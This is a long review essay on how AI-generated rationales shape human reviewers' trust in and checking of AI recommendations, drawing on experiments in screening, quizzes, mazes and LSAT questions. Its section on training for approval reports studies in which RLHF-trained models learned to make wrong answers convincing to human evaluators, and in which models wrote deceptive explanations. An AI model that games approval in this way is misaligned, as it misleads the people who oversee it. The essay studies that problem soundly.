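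More compliance brought no gain because the extra compliance was mostly with rejections, and some of those were wrong. According to Okoone's summary, screeners with a rationale passed fewer entries that a panel of four experts would have rejected, but rejected substantially more that the panel would have kept. That is a bad tradeoff in a first screening round, because a weak entry that passes is reviewed again in the next round, while a wrongly rejected entry is out of the competition and nobody has a reason to reopen it. Similarly, nobody has a reason to reopen a refused housing claim unless the claimant appeals.

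Ayoubi's abstract attributes the wrong rejections to a loss of "productive overrides", where a person correctly overrides a wrong recommendation. The proposed explanation is that screeners read the rationale instead of checking the entry themselves. Wright's trade-press report on the latest version, *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), summed this up as "people stop checking". That overstates the figures, since screeners who saw recommendations still overrode about a quarter of them.

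The early analysis also includes some evidence in favour of rationales. The researchers tracked mouse activity and found that screeners who clicked more on a recommendation to fail an entry on objective grounds were more likely to override it, especially when it came with a rationale. The rationale may have given them a factual claim to check. But they may instead have already doubted the recommendation and clicked around for grounds to reject it.

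The effect on unconventional proposals is less certain. In 2025, Lane and colleagues wrote that the rationale "may" increase rejection of unconventional entries with high potential, and called the evidence concerning. Ayoubi's abstract is firmer about wrong rejections but does not single out unconventional entries. These could plausibly be wrongly rejected most often, because a model can easily write a fluent paragraph about how an unusual idea fails a standard criterion. But with only 48 entries, the number that were both unusual and good must have been small.

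The experiment is also weaker evidence about workload than its setting suggests. The 228 people made 3,002 decisions, or about 13 each. The working-paper abstract describes rapid screening under high cognitive load, but 13 decisions are less than a day's work in many offices, and nothing like the pace of insurance reviewers who have reportedly spent seconds on a claim. The material and criteria were real, but nobody did the job for months. GPT-4 is also several model generations old. A rejection counted as "wrong" if four experts disagreed with it, which is a reasonable standard for early ideas but less clear-cut than an income test.

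### Answering without knowing

The screeners could only pass or fail an entry, but most reviewers can also put off the decision and ask for more information. The caseworker in the housing example could write to the claimant to ask what the €1,200 was. To do that, she has to notice that she doesn't know enough to decide, and a ready answer on the screen may make that less likely.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Some could ask an AI for help. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong. One experiment used wrong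 replies generated in advance. The accuracy figures below therefore reflect the choice of questions and don't show how often AI systems err in general. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but often got the others right.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the fourth study, with 853 people, the AI's advice appeared automatically, which makes it the closest to an office where every file arrives with a recommendation. People declined 35% of the time without the advice and 1% with it.

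The second study also measured confidence. Average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it, while the rate of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. When the researchers paid people 10 cents for a correct answer and charged them 10 cents for a wrong one, people with access to AI consulted it somewhat less (4.93 times in six questions, down from 5.44) and were right more often (17%), but they still declined only 2% of the time. In the third study, the researchers reminded people of the money before every question. The share who declined with AI available rose from 2% to 8%, compared with 41% among people with the same incentive but no AI.

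Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool can't explain the fall in "I don't know" answers, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions to defeat the model, so their delegation may still have been sensible. Someone used to assistants that are usually right has reason to expect another right answer. Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile for anyone who is more than 50% sure. If the confidence ratings are read as percentages, people with AI and money at stake averaged 73.5, so their confidence generally justified answering. People without AI averaged 37.7 and arguably should have declined more often than they did. On this reading, the advice did harm by making people feel sure, and raising the penalty for mistakes does little to correct that.

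A rule such as "refer doubtful files to a senior colleague" may stop working, even when reviewers follow it, if fluent rationales make fewer files seem doubtful. An office can have the system help decide which files are doubtful. MIT Solve built a screening tool with Harvard Business School and the University of Washington that does this. The tool, described in MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?*, estimates each application's chance of advancing and sorts it into "Pass", "Fail" or "To Review". Staff can then see from the start which applications are marked as doubtful, but this doesn't help with errors in the other two groups.

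Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania call the broader pattern "cognitive surrender". In their experiments, people answered reasoning and knowledge questions and could consult a chatbot whose accuracy the researchers secretly varied. Futurism reported that in one experiment with 359 participants, people who consulted the chatbot followed its correct advice 92.7% of the time and its faulty advice 79.8% of the time, so their discernment, the gap between the two rates, was about 13 points. These rates cover only questions on which people chose to consult the chatbot, probably because they were unsure. A reviewer who sees a recommendation on every file might follow a smaller share of them. Marcoccia and colleagues add that Shaw and Nave's participants became less accurate but more confident when the chatbot erred, and that neither incentives nor time pressure eliminated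 the pattern.

Neither study varied whether the advice came with reasons. Their results show the effect of having an AI answer available, and would be just as relevant to a system that displays only "reject". Of the studies in this section, only the MIT Solve experiment isolates the effect of the rationale, which was narrower than the effect of the advice.

### One error in 20 files, then one in 500

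The small payments in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments made people somewhat more careful. But Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, two professors at the Wharton business school, argue that paying reviewers properly for accuracy becomes harder as the model improves. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox, and the school's online magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, summarises their argument.

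Suppose the housing office gives a caseworker 20 files a day. Checking a recommendation properly takes her six minutes more than skimming it, and she values that time and effort at €3. A proper check catches four out of five errors, while skimming catches none. At first the model is wrong on one file in 20, so she gets one error a day on average. Then the city buys a model that is wrong on one file in 500, so she gets one error about every five working weeks.

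| Invented example | One error in 20 files | One error in 500 files |
|---|---|---|
| Proper checks needed to catch one error | 25 | 625 |
| Cost of those checks | €75 | €1,875 |
| Chance that 100 files approved unread contain no error | Less than 1% | 82% |

Each check takes her as much effort as before but is 25 times less likely to find anything. She will also come to think from experience that checking is unnecessary, because if she approves a whole week's files unread, there is an 82% chance that nothing goes wrong.

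The office could pay her a bonus for every file that turns out to have been decided correctly. With the first model, 95% of her decisions are correct if she skims and 99% if she checks. Checking takes €3 of effort and raises her chance of the bonus by 4 percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least €75 a file to make checking worthwhile. With the better model, the figures are 99.8% and 99.96%, a difference of only 0.16 points, so the bonus has to be at least €1,875 a file. The office would owe it on almost every file, because almost all of them are decided correctly whether or not she checks.

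*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) gives a general version of the argument. The final output is wrong only if the AI errs, with probability p, and the person fails to detect the error. If e is the person's effort and q(e) the chance that this effort detects an error, then

probability of a wrong output = p(1 − q(e))

Effort affects the outcome only through p × q(e), which approaches zero as p does, however hard the person works. The paper proves that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining any effort grows without limit as the AI improves.

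An office could instead pay reviewers only for the errors they catch. The reward per catch would still have to be €1,875, but the office would pay it so rarely that the average cost would be about €3 a file. Somebody would then have to confirm each catch, and reviewers who earn money by overriding would have a reason to override too much. A fine for each missed error would have to be just as large, and few employers can take €1,875 out of a caseworker's wages.

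Checking may still be worth the cost to the city. If a wrongful refusal does €3,000 of harm, spending €1,875 to prevent one is reasonable. The paradox is that the office wants the checking done but cannot afford the accuracy bonuses to pay for it. According to Knowledge at Wharton, rational managers might instead delay the better model, rely on it without real review, or prefer a less reliable model that keeps people engaged. The last option would be a mistake in the housing example, because the weaker model with a diligent reviewer leaves ten errors in 1,000 files, while the better model with no review leaves two.

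A more useful suggestion in the same article is to choose systems whose weaknesses are predictable. Suppose all the better model's errors occur in files where relatives have transferred money, and those files are 4% of the total. One in 20 of those files then contains an error, and the caseworker can check 20 files properly instead of having to check 500.

A rationale can change both the cost of a check and the chance that it catches an error. If a good rationale cuts the check from six minutes to one and the caseworker catches as many errors as before, each caught error costs about €310 instead of €1,875. If the rationale also halves her catch rate because she no longer opens the documents, she misses 60% of the errors instead of 20%, but each caught error still costs only €625. An office that tracked only the cost per caught error would see this as an improvement.

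The argument is a model of incentives and leaves out people who check because they care about the claimant or would be ashamed to sign something unread. Knowledge at Wharton holds that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when a system rarely fails. That may be true, but neither it nor the equations measure how much attention drops as the error rate falls from one in 20 to one in 500. People can miss errors that are far more common than one in 500, as Skitka's students did when they followed most of their aid's wrong directives.

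### What a reviewer needs in order to keep checking

Pay does not help a reviewer who is too tired to check or no longer knows how. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI wears down the abilities it requires. They write about agents, which carry out many steps of a task with little human direction and ask a person to approve some of them. People who face a stream of these requests develop "approval fatigue" and stop attending to what they approve.

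Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewers first need attention, which employers should protect by rotating people through the role and training them to recognise fatigue. Reviewers also need situation awareness, an understanding of what is going on in the case and what the system has done so far. People lose it as they move from doing the work to watching it, so the software should help them regain it. Mitchell and colleagues also want developers to build in friction, meaning deliberate points at which the process slows down and the person has to think. Finally, they want employers to preserve reviewers' skill at the underlying task, because reviewers can't take over work they have forgotten how to do or never learned.

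Experience reading complete files is easy to neglect. A caseworker who assessed housing claims by hand for ten years knows that people put explanatory notes on the last page of an upload. A colleague who started after the model was introduced may have read hundreds of rationales but very few complete files. Both satisfy a rule that a trained person must approve each refusal. Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticize governance frameworks for listing what overseers must be able to do while hardly addressing whether a person can realistically do it at every decision.

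Theirs is a position paper that draws on other people's research, and much of its evidence on agents comes from programmers. In one study they cite, experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. This clearly resembles a reviewer trusting a tidy rationale, but programmers supervise long chains of actions on work that is partly their own, while a caseworker decides separate files about strangers. The evidence that skills fade when people use AI is also newer and thinner than the evidence that people follow wrong advice.

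Mitchell and colleagues also raise the possibility that weak oversight feeds back into the systems through training. If the housing office treats every approved recommendation as correct and trains its next model on past decisions, that model will learn from the refusal that counted a sister's loan as income.

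## Why does fluent, confident prose persuade reviewers?

In most of the experiments above, a written rationale made people more likely to accept a recommendation, whether or not the recommendation was right. Researchers have suggested that people may respond to the mere presence of a reason, mistake ease of reading for truth, or take length, confidence and visible steps as signs of competence. Developers may also be training models to write text that has these effects. The housing rationale has all of these features, as does most text from language models, so the explanations are hard to test separately.

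### Any reason at all

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment at a library copying machine. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), Langer, Blank and Chanowitz had an experimenter ask 120 people who were about to use the machine for permission to go first. The experimenter gave some people no reason, some a real one ("because I'm in a rush") and others an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). When the experimenter had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed when given no reason, 94% when given the real reason and 93% when given the empty one.

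That result holds only for the small favour. When the experimenter had 20 pages, 24% of people agreed whether they heard the empty reason or none, compared with 42% who heard the real reason. The groups for the small favour had only about 15 people each. According to the summary in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), the theory behind the study was that people weigh a reason carefully only if something prompts them to. Refusing a family's rent money might prompt a reviewer to do so, though perhaps less reliably after dozens of files in one day.

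People at copying machines also distinguish between reasons. In the first of four follow-up studies, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985) found that they complied less often when the experimenter said they didn't want to wait than when the experimenter said they felt ill. Later writers often cite the original study without mentioning such limits. It had 1,514 citations by 2024, and the blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) gives examples of uncritical ones.

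Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested the same idea on software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for a fictional mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw "placebic" ones, which have the form of a reason but carry no information. One placebic explanation was that the app needed users' details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". Trust ratings were similar with real and placebic explanations, and mostly lower with none. Four people in each group that saw explanations chose the salad, compared with nobody in the group that saw none.

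With groups of ten, that difference could be due to chance. The placebic text about lunch also had some content, a promise of the best result for anyone who followed the recommendation. The four people who then chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have acted on that promise.

A reason apparently has to look sensible, at least at a glance, to persuade people. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that participants underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human. In Kim and colleagues' trivia experiment, self-contradictory rationales persuaded fewer people than consistent ones.

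If fluent prose persuades by itself, a well-written text about the wrong case should persuade too. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quality Without Usefulness*, but their readers were language models, so the results only hint at how people would respond. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 estimated how far off a forecast of a household's electricity use was. Their average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 without a narrative, 3.95 with the right narrative and 3.90 with one written for a different forecast. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between these conditions. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text, rather than its content, raised confidence. The differences were small, though, and the rise with the mismatched narrative narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .051).

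### Ease of reading

Processing fluency is how easily a person takes something in. The theory is that people notice this ease and mistake it for a sign that the text is true or that they have understood it. A caseworker who finds three tidy paragraphs easy to read may therefore conclude that the claim they describe has no problems.

Some evidence fits this account. *Writing Better Software Explanations* (2026) cites a study in which language models' answers to programming questions often contained errors, yet users might still prefer them because they were well written. Participants in Palod and colleagues' study also preferred tidy justifications to messy reasoning traces. But well-written answers tend to differ from others in length, structure and tone, so neither result shows that ease of reading was the cause.

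*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) studied fluency in a larger experiment. It gave 559 people in the United States ten logical-reasoning questions in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and a chatbot to consult. One group saw only the chatbot's answers. Another saw each answer with a short summary of the model's reasoning, and a third saw the full reasoning trace before they could reveal the answer. The model was right on five of the ten questions. At the end, participants estimated how many questions they had answered correctly.

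The summaries made no difference to performance. People who saw them got 6.11 questions right on average, compared with 6.18 for people who saw only answers. But the people who saw summaries trusted the system more (3.83 on a five-point scale, against 3.61) and found it more interesting and exciting to use.

Fernandes and colleagues then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor. They found that hedonic appeal linked the reasoning text to people's overestimates of their own scores, but trust did not when the analysis included both. They interpret this as a sign of fluency. That is plausible but goes beyond what they measured, since a text can be exciting without being easy to read. The same questionnaire had a separate scale for clarity and ease of use, which seems closer to fluency, and the summaries did not significantly raise scores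 on it.

The effect through hedonic appeal was also small, at roughly 0.14 of a question out of ten when converted from the analysis's standardised units. Participants rated the chatbot after finishing all the questions, so those who thought they had done well may have enjoyed it more for that reason.

### Length and a confident tone

A person who gives a long, confident answer often knows the subject, but a language model can produce one with almost no extra computation whether or not the answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much such answers mislead readers, in experiments with 301 people.

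Each participant saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Participants never saw the model's confidence. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all of which are now old.

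One of their measures is how often a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' own confidence scored between 75% and 78%, while readers of the ordinary explanations scored only 59% to 60%. So the models' confidence contained usable information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed little of it. People also tended to overestimate the accuracy of the two older models' answers, which were to multiple-choice questions.

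In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length and stated certainty of the model's answers from question to question for each participant. Some answers were only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]", typically nine words long. Others gave a short explanation, typically of 24 to 34 words, or a long one of 64 to 115. Participants were more confident with short explanations than with the bare sentence, and more confident still with long ones. But long explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with the bare sentence, and the statistical analysis favoured no real difference.

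This is fairly good evidence that extra text can raise readers' confidence without informing them. It does not show that length alone is responsible, because a longer explanation also contains more reasons. The participants mostly lacked the knowledge to judge those reasons, which covered subjects up to professional level. A caseworker who knows the income rule might benefit more from a longer rationale, at least if the extra sentences mention facts she can check.

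Stated certainty also strongly affected how people rated answers. Ratings were lowest when the model wrote that it was not sure and highest when it wrote that it was sure. This could be useful if the wording reflected the model's actual confidence, which Steyvers and colleagues simulated by keeping only the ratings where the two matched. Readers then became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But knowing that an answer is doubtful helps little if the reader has no better one, and the accuracy of readers' own final answers did not improve.

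Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, isolated tone more cleanly by changing a single sentence. Their 68 participants checked factual claims with the help of a language model's answers and rationales. Some rationales ended with a statement that the model was certain of its reasoning, some with a statement that it was hesitant, and some with neither. These statements contained nothing about the claim itself. Participants accepted 96% of answers when the rationale ended with the statement of certainty, 91% when it had neither statement, and 84% when it ended with the statement of hesitancy.

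A more forceful style does not always persuade, though. In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, extremely persuasive rationales raised reliance less than neutral ones did. *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (Okoso, Yang and Baba, 2025) compared neutral explanations with versions in other tones, such as formal, authoritative or humorous. Tone influenced people's opinions on controversial topics overall, but its effect on their predictions of whether a defendant would reoffend, a task closer to an office decision, depended on the reader. Across the study, older people were more easily swayed. Participants always saw the neutral explanations first, so practice may account for some of the changes.

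### Visible steps

A rationale that sets out its steps looks checkable, and that alone might persuade people, even if they don't check it.

The full traces in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment seem at first to show this. People who saw them trusted the system more than people who saw only answers (3.80 against 3.61), but they got fewer questions right (5.46 against 6.18) and overestimated their scores by more (2.44 questions against 1.74). The researchers attribute this to an illusion of understanding, in which people feel they have reasoned through a problem they have only read about.

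But the traces did not make people think they had done better. Participants estimated they got 7.91 questions right with full traces and 7.92 with only answers. The overestimates grew because actual scores fell and people didn't notice. That is a problem for review, but it is weaker evidence for an illusion than higher estimates would have been.

The fall in scores has other possible causes. The full traces came from gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, because the full reasoning of GPT-5, the model used for the other two groups, is not available. The researchers chose questions on which both models gave the same answers, but the two models may write very differently. People in the full-trace group also had to press a button to see the answer. Neither problem affects the comparison between summaries and bare answers, which showed no change in scores.

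The full traces also indicate that ease of reading is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They raised trust as much as a short summary did, even though about a tenth of the people who saw them described them as a burden and one called them "so incredibly long". The traces may have raised trust by looking thorough. In their comments, 35% of the full-trace group described using the model as their main source of answers, compared with 27.5% of the summary group. Forming their own answer first and comparing it with the model's was described by 21% of the full-trace group and 29% of the summary group.

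Sun and colleagues planted an error in half of their rationales to test whether people notice when a visible step is wrong. In one, the model correctly answered that Miami is not on the American West Coast, but its rationale placed the city in California before concluding that it lies on the Atlantic. People accepted 94% of answers with sound rationales and 86% of those with flawed ones. Many said they had used the steps to check the model, and the lower acceptance rate for flawed rationales suggests that some did.

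The result is less encouraging about reviewers' ability to catch errors than it sounds. In the Miami example, the answer was right even when the rationale was wrong, so anyone who rejected it because of the flaw rejected a correct answer. The housing rationale has the opposite problem, because its steps are consistent but its conclusion is wrong. A planted factual error changed acceptance by 8 percentage points, while the sentence about certainty changed it by up to 12. In a study of this size, the two effects may not really differ, but ideally the error would matter far more.

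### Training for approval

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what the raters prefer. If the raters can't check everything, the training also rewards answers that only look right.

The measures used for reviewers show why. If a model is right with probability p, and raters approve correct answers at rate H and incorrect ones at rate F, then

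approval rate = pH + (1 − p)F

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time (p), and reviewers approve 90% of its right answers (H) and 50% of its wrong ones (F). Its overall approval rate is then 74%. The model can raise this to 76% by being right 65% of the time. It can also reach 76% without getting more answers right, by making its wrong answers convincing enough that reviewers approve 55% of them. Nobody can tell from the ratings alone which of these changes occurred.

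In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval in two tasks, answering questions about long passages and writing computer programs. They then had people with limited time evaluate the output. After the training, people approved more of the answers, but the answers were not correct more often, and the evaluators approved more of the incorrect ones. The models were small even then, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems, but the time limit makes the evaluators more like office reviewers.

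The models in that study were not told to mislead, but the model in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models* (Danry et al., 2025) was. Participants judged news headlines, and deceptive explanations changed their beliefs more than honest explanations or a bare wrong label of "true" or "false" did. Logically invalid explanations were less convincing, so readers did respond to some features of the argument. But a model can write a logically valid explanation that misstates the facts.

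Automated quality scores could create a similar pressure. The narratives in Lukassen and colleagues' experiments came from a method that had scored highly for plausibility, coherence and comprehensibility in an earlier study. Across 2,730 judgments by language models, the narratives did not significantly improve accuracy on any of five tasks. Lukassen and colleagues suggest that developers who optimise text for such scores may inadvertently optimise it for persuasion, although they call this a conjecture and did not train any models to test it.

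One of the five tasks resembles the housing case. The researchers made a forecast unreliable by corrupting the household's past electricity readings, then had a model write a narrative about the forecast. The narrative described the corrupted figures as if they were sensible. The judging models correctly flagged 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without a narrative, but only 15% with one.

Lukassen and colleagues describe this as false reassurance. The judges accepted 70% of the unreliable forecasts without a narrative and 85% with one, while their acceptance of reliable forecasts rose from 95% to 98.3%. Discernment, the gap between the two acceptance rates, fell from 25 points to about 13, but d′ hardly changed, from 1.12 to 1.08. So, as in the invented housing office, the narratives seem mainly to have made the judges more willing to accept any forecast, and hardly worse at telling reliable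 forecasts from unreliable ones.

### What a test of fluency would need

The evidence is cleanest for stated certainty, because Sun and colleagues changed one sentence and left the rest of the text alone. The evidence on length is nearly as good. Fluency is the most popular explanation but has the weakest direct support, since none of these experiments varied how easy the same reasons were to read while keeping length and tone fixed. Fernandes and colleagues call for an experiment that varies fluency at a fixed length.

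In the housing office, such a test could give caseworkers the same facts and arithmetic in two versions of equal length, one smooth and one clumsy. If the smooth version raised acceptance of wrong recommendations more than of right ones, ease of reading would be worsening caseworkers' judgement. If it raised both equally, ease of reading would only be making them more likely to accept any recommendation. If it made no difference, the office could turn from polish to the other features, starting with sentences such as "no exemption applies", which sound certain and give the caseworker nothing to check.

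Even if fluent prose were proven to persuade reviewers, that would not be a reason to ask for worse prose. The caseworker is most likely to catch the mistake from the rationale by reading the line that lists the €1,200 as income, and clumsy writing would make that line harder to find.

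## When does a rationale help a reviewer catch an error?

The best argument for written rationales is that checking an answer can be much quicker than finding it. On this view, the rationales in many experiments did little to help reviewers tell right answers from wrong ones because they did not make the answers any easier to check.

### When checking is worth the effort

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that overreliance is partly a choice rather than an unavoidable bias. A person can accept a recommendation with almost no effort, or she can engage with the task by solving it herself or checking the recommendation. She weighs the effort of each option against what she gains by being right, though not necessarily consciously. They suggest that earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations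 because using the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, if an AI estimates the calories in a meal and lists its guess for each ingredient, checking those guesses is hardly easier than estimating the total.

Suppose a caseworker is willing to spend up to ten minutes making sure a file is right. If reassessing it takes 30 minutes and checking the rationale takes five, she will check a file that she would otherwise have approved unread. If reassessing takes only five minutes, she will do that with or without a rationale. If reassessing takes 30 minutes and checking the rationale takes 20, she will do neither. The rationale changes her behaviour only when she is willing to spend enough time to check it but not enough to reassess the file.

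Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in five maze experiments with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to decide which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about four times in five. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

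In 10-by-10 mazes, the highlighted path made no difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. The researchers had expected it to help in 25-by-25 mazes, but found no clear effect there either. In 50-by-50 mazes, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions and, in an exploratory analysis, chose the right exit more often.

The second experiment is more worrying for written rationales. Some people saw the same path written out as directions ("left, up, right" and so on) beside the maze, and they accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the highlighted path. In an exploratory comparison, they did no better than people who saw no explanation. To use the directions, a person has to follow every one through the maze, which is nearly as much work as solving it.

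The third experiment made mistakes as obvious as possible by turning the path blue once it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. But an office could not copy this design, because a system that could mark its own errors would not need a reviewer to find them.

In the fourth experiment, people also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. Payment had less effect in Marcoccia and colleagues' film quiz, perhaps because effort does little to help someone remember a detail like the colour of a cartoon turtle. In the last maze experiment, people could give up some of their pay to get an explanation, and they gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for the highlighted path than for the written directions.

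These results are good evidence that people check more when checking is easy and worthwhile. They are weaker evidence about office work, because mazes are low-stakes, some participants enjoyed them, and the researchers made sure that every wrong explanation contained a visible mistake.

### What makes a recommendation verifiable

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the recommendation. It compares the maze to a class of computer science problems that are slow to solve but whose solutions are quick to check.

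Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the AI's explanations allowed verification, then looked at which showed complementary performance, meaning that a person and an AI together did better than either alone. They judged that the explanations allowed verification in five results, and all five showed complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three people also achieved it with just the AI's recommendations and confidence scores. The pattern is neat, but Fok and Weld made the judgments about verification themselves, and the studies already had results when they did so.

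Fok and Weld also argue that faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision, because a justification that the model made up afterwards can still help a reviewer if she can check it.

Two invented insurance claims show how some rationales are much easier to check than others. In the first, a policy covers water damage only if the customer reports it within 30 days. The model recommends rejecting the claim. According to the rationale, the plumber's report on page 3 dates the leak to 4 March, and the claim arrived on 20 April, 47 days later. The reviewer opens page 3 and, after about a minute, sees that the plumber wrote 24 March. The customer reported the leak after 27 days, within the limit, so the stated reason is wrong.

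In the second claim, a man reports a stolen bicycle, and the model recommends "reject" because his account "lacks credibility". This rationale doesn't point the reviewer to a page she can check. To verify it, she must read his statement, the police report and the transcript of his phone call, then decide whether she believes him. That is the whole assessment, so the rationale saves her no work unless she accepts the recommendation without checking it.

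A more specific rationale would help a little. It might note, with page numbers, that the man gave the time of the theft as 9 p.m. on the form and 11 p.m. on the phone. The reviewer could quickly confirm both times, but she would still have to decide whether an honest person might make that mistake. The confirmed details could even make a poor conclusion look well founded, as partly accurate rationales seem to have done in Kayser and colleagues' X-ray experiment.

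The check on the first claim also has limits. Fok and Weld point out that a maze path that goes through a wall does not prove that the exit is wrong, because another path might lead there. Similarly, correcting the date removes one reason for refusing the claim, but the refusal could still be right if the policy had lapsed. If page 3 had confirmed the model's date, the refusal could still be wrong, because a clause on page 9 might extend the deadline for customers in hospital.

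Some questions also require comparing answers. Fok and Weld expect that a path to one exit would not help people much if they had to find the nearest of three exits, but that the shortest path to each of the three would. They did not test this, but a later experiment tested something similar with text.

### A test with law-school questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, report one of the most favourable results for written rationales. They gave 80 university students ten LSAT questions, each with four options and an answer from ChatGPT-5, and chose the questions so that the model was right six times out of ten. One group of 20 saw only the model's answer, while the other three groups also saw additional material.

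| Shown with the model's answer | Acceptance when right | Recovery when wrong | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's rationale | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The model's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The students who saw the model's rationale were the only group to beat the model's own score of 60%, but they still failed to correct more than half of its errors.

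"Recovery" here means that a student rejected the wrong answer and then chose the right one from the other three. A student who rejected it but chose another wrong option did not recover, so the figures give only an upper limit on how often students accepted a wrong recommendation. That limit is 52.5% with the rationale and 72.5% without it.

That is still enough for a rough comparison. With the rationale, discernment was at least 37 points (89.2 minus 52.5). To match this, students who saw only the answer would have had to accept just 26% of wrong answers while accepting 62.5% of right ones, and choose little better than at random among the remaining options. This is unlikely, so the rationale probably improved discernment.

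Correcting an AI's error also depends on how well people can do the task themselves. Fok and Weld imagine two people who can always tell whether an AI is right, using an AI that is right only 10% of the time. On their own, one person gets 80% of answers right and the other gets 50%. With the AI, they reach 82% and 55%, because each still has to solve the other 90% of cases alone.

There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on this experiment. The groups were small, and none of them worked without AI. Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, probably by mistake. The students were paid in Israeli shekels but read the questions in English, which may not have been their first language, so the rationales may have helped some of them simply to understand the questions. In Fernandes and colleagues' much larger experiment with LSAT-style questions,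 short summaries of the model's reasoning did not improve scores.

The content of the rationales may explain the different results. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two about every option, not just the one it preferred. If students saw all of these, they could compare the options, much as a path to each exit would let them do. Fok and Weld judged that the LSAT rationales in Bansal and colleagues' earlier experiment did not help with verification. Either the new rationales were better for this purpose, or that judgment was too strict.

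Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. Among 100 students, those without AI got 24.6% right. The four groups with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5% and did not differ significantly from one another. Students with a written rationale recovered from only 16.2% of errors, the lowest rate of any group with AI, although the differences in recovery narrowly missed significance.

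In a smaller experiment, 27 students answered each visual puzzle first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and finally after seeing an explanation, either a written rationale or a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed after the AI's answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation.

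Readers have to translate a written account of a visual pattern back into a picture. But the two tasks differed in other ways too. The puzzle rationales came from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the researchers had asked to explain only the best option. The puzzles also had eight options instead of four, so a student who rejected a wrong answer and guessed was less likely to pick the right one.

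### Reading the evidence or reading the rationale

A rationale can make evidence easier to check, but people may also read it instead of the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people recruited online each assessed eight claims taken from fact-checking websites. For each claim, participants saw a language model's verdict and its degree of certainty, and could open two evidence documents on the same screen with one click. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, a second saw reasons for the degree of certainty, and a third saw no reasons. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

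People used the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. The rationales made no significant difference to either figure, but they did make people less likely to open both documents for every claim. Among participants who saw no rationales, 83% did so, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw them.

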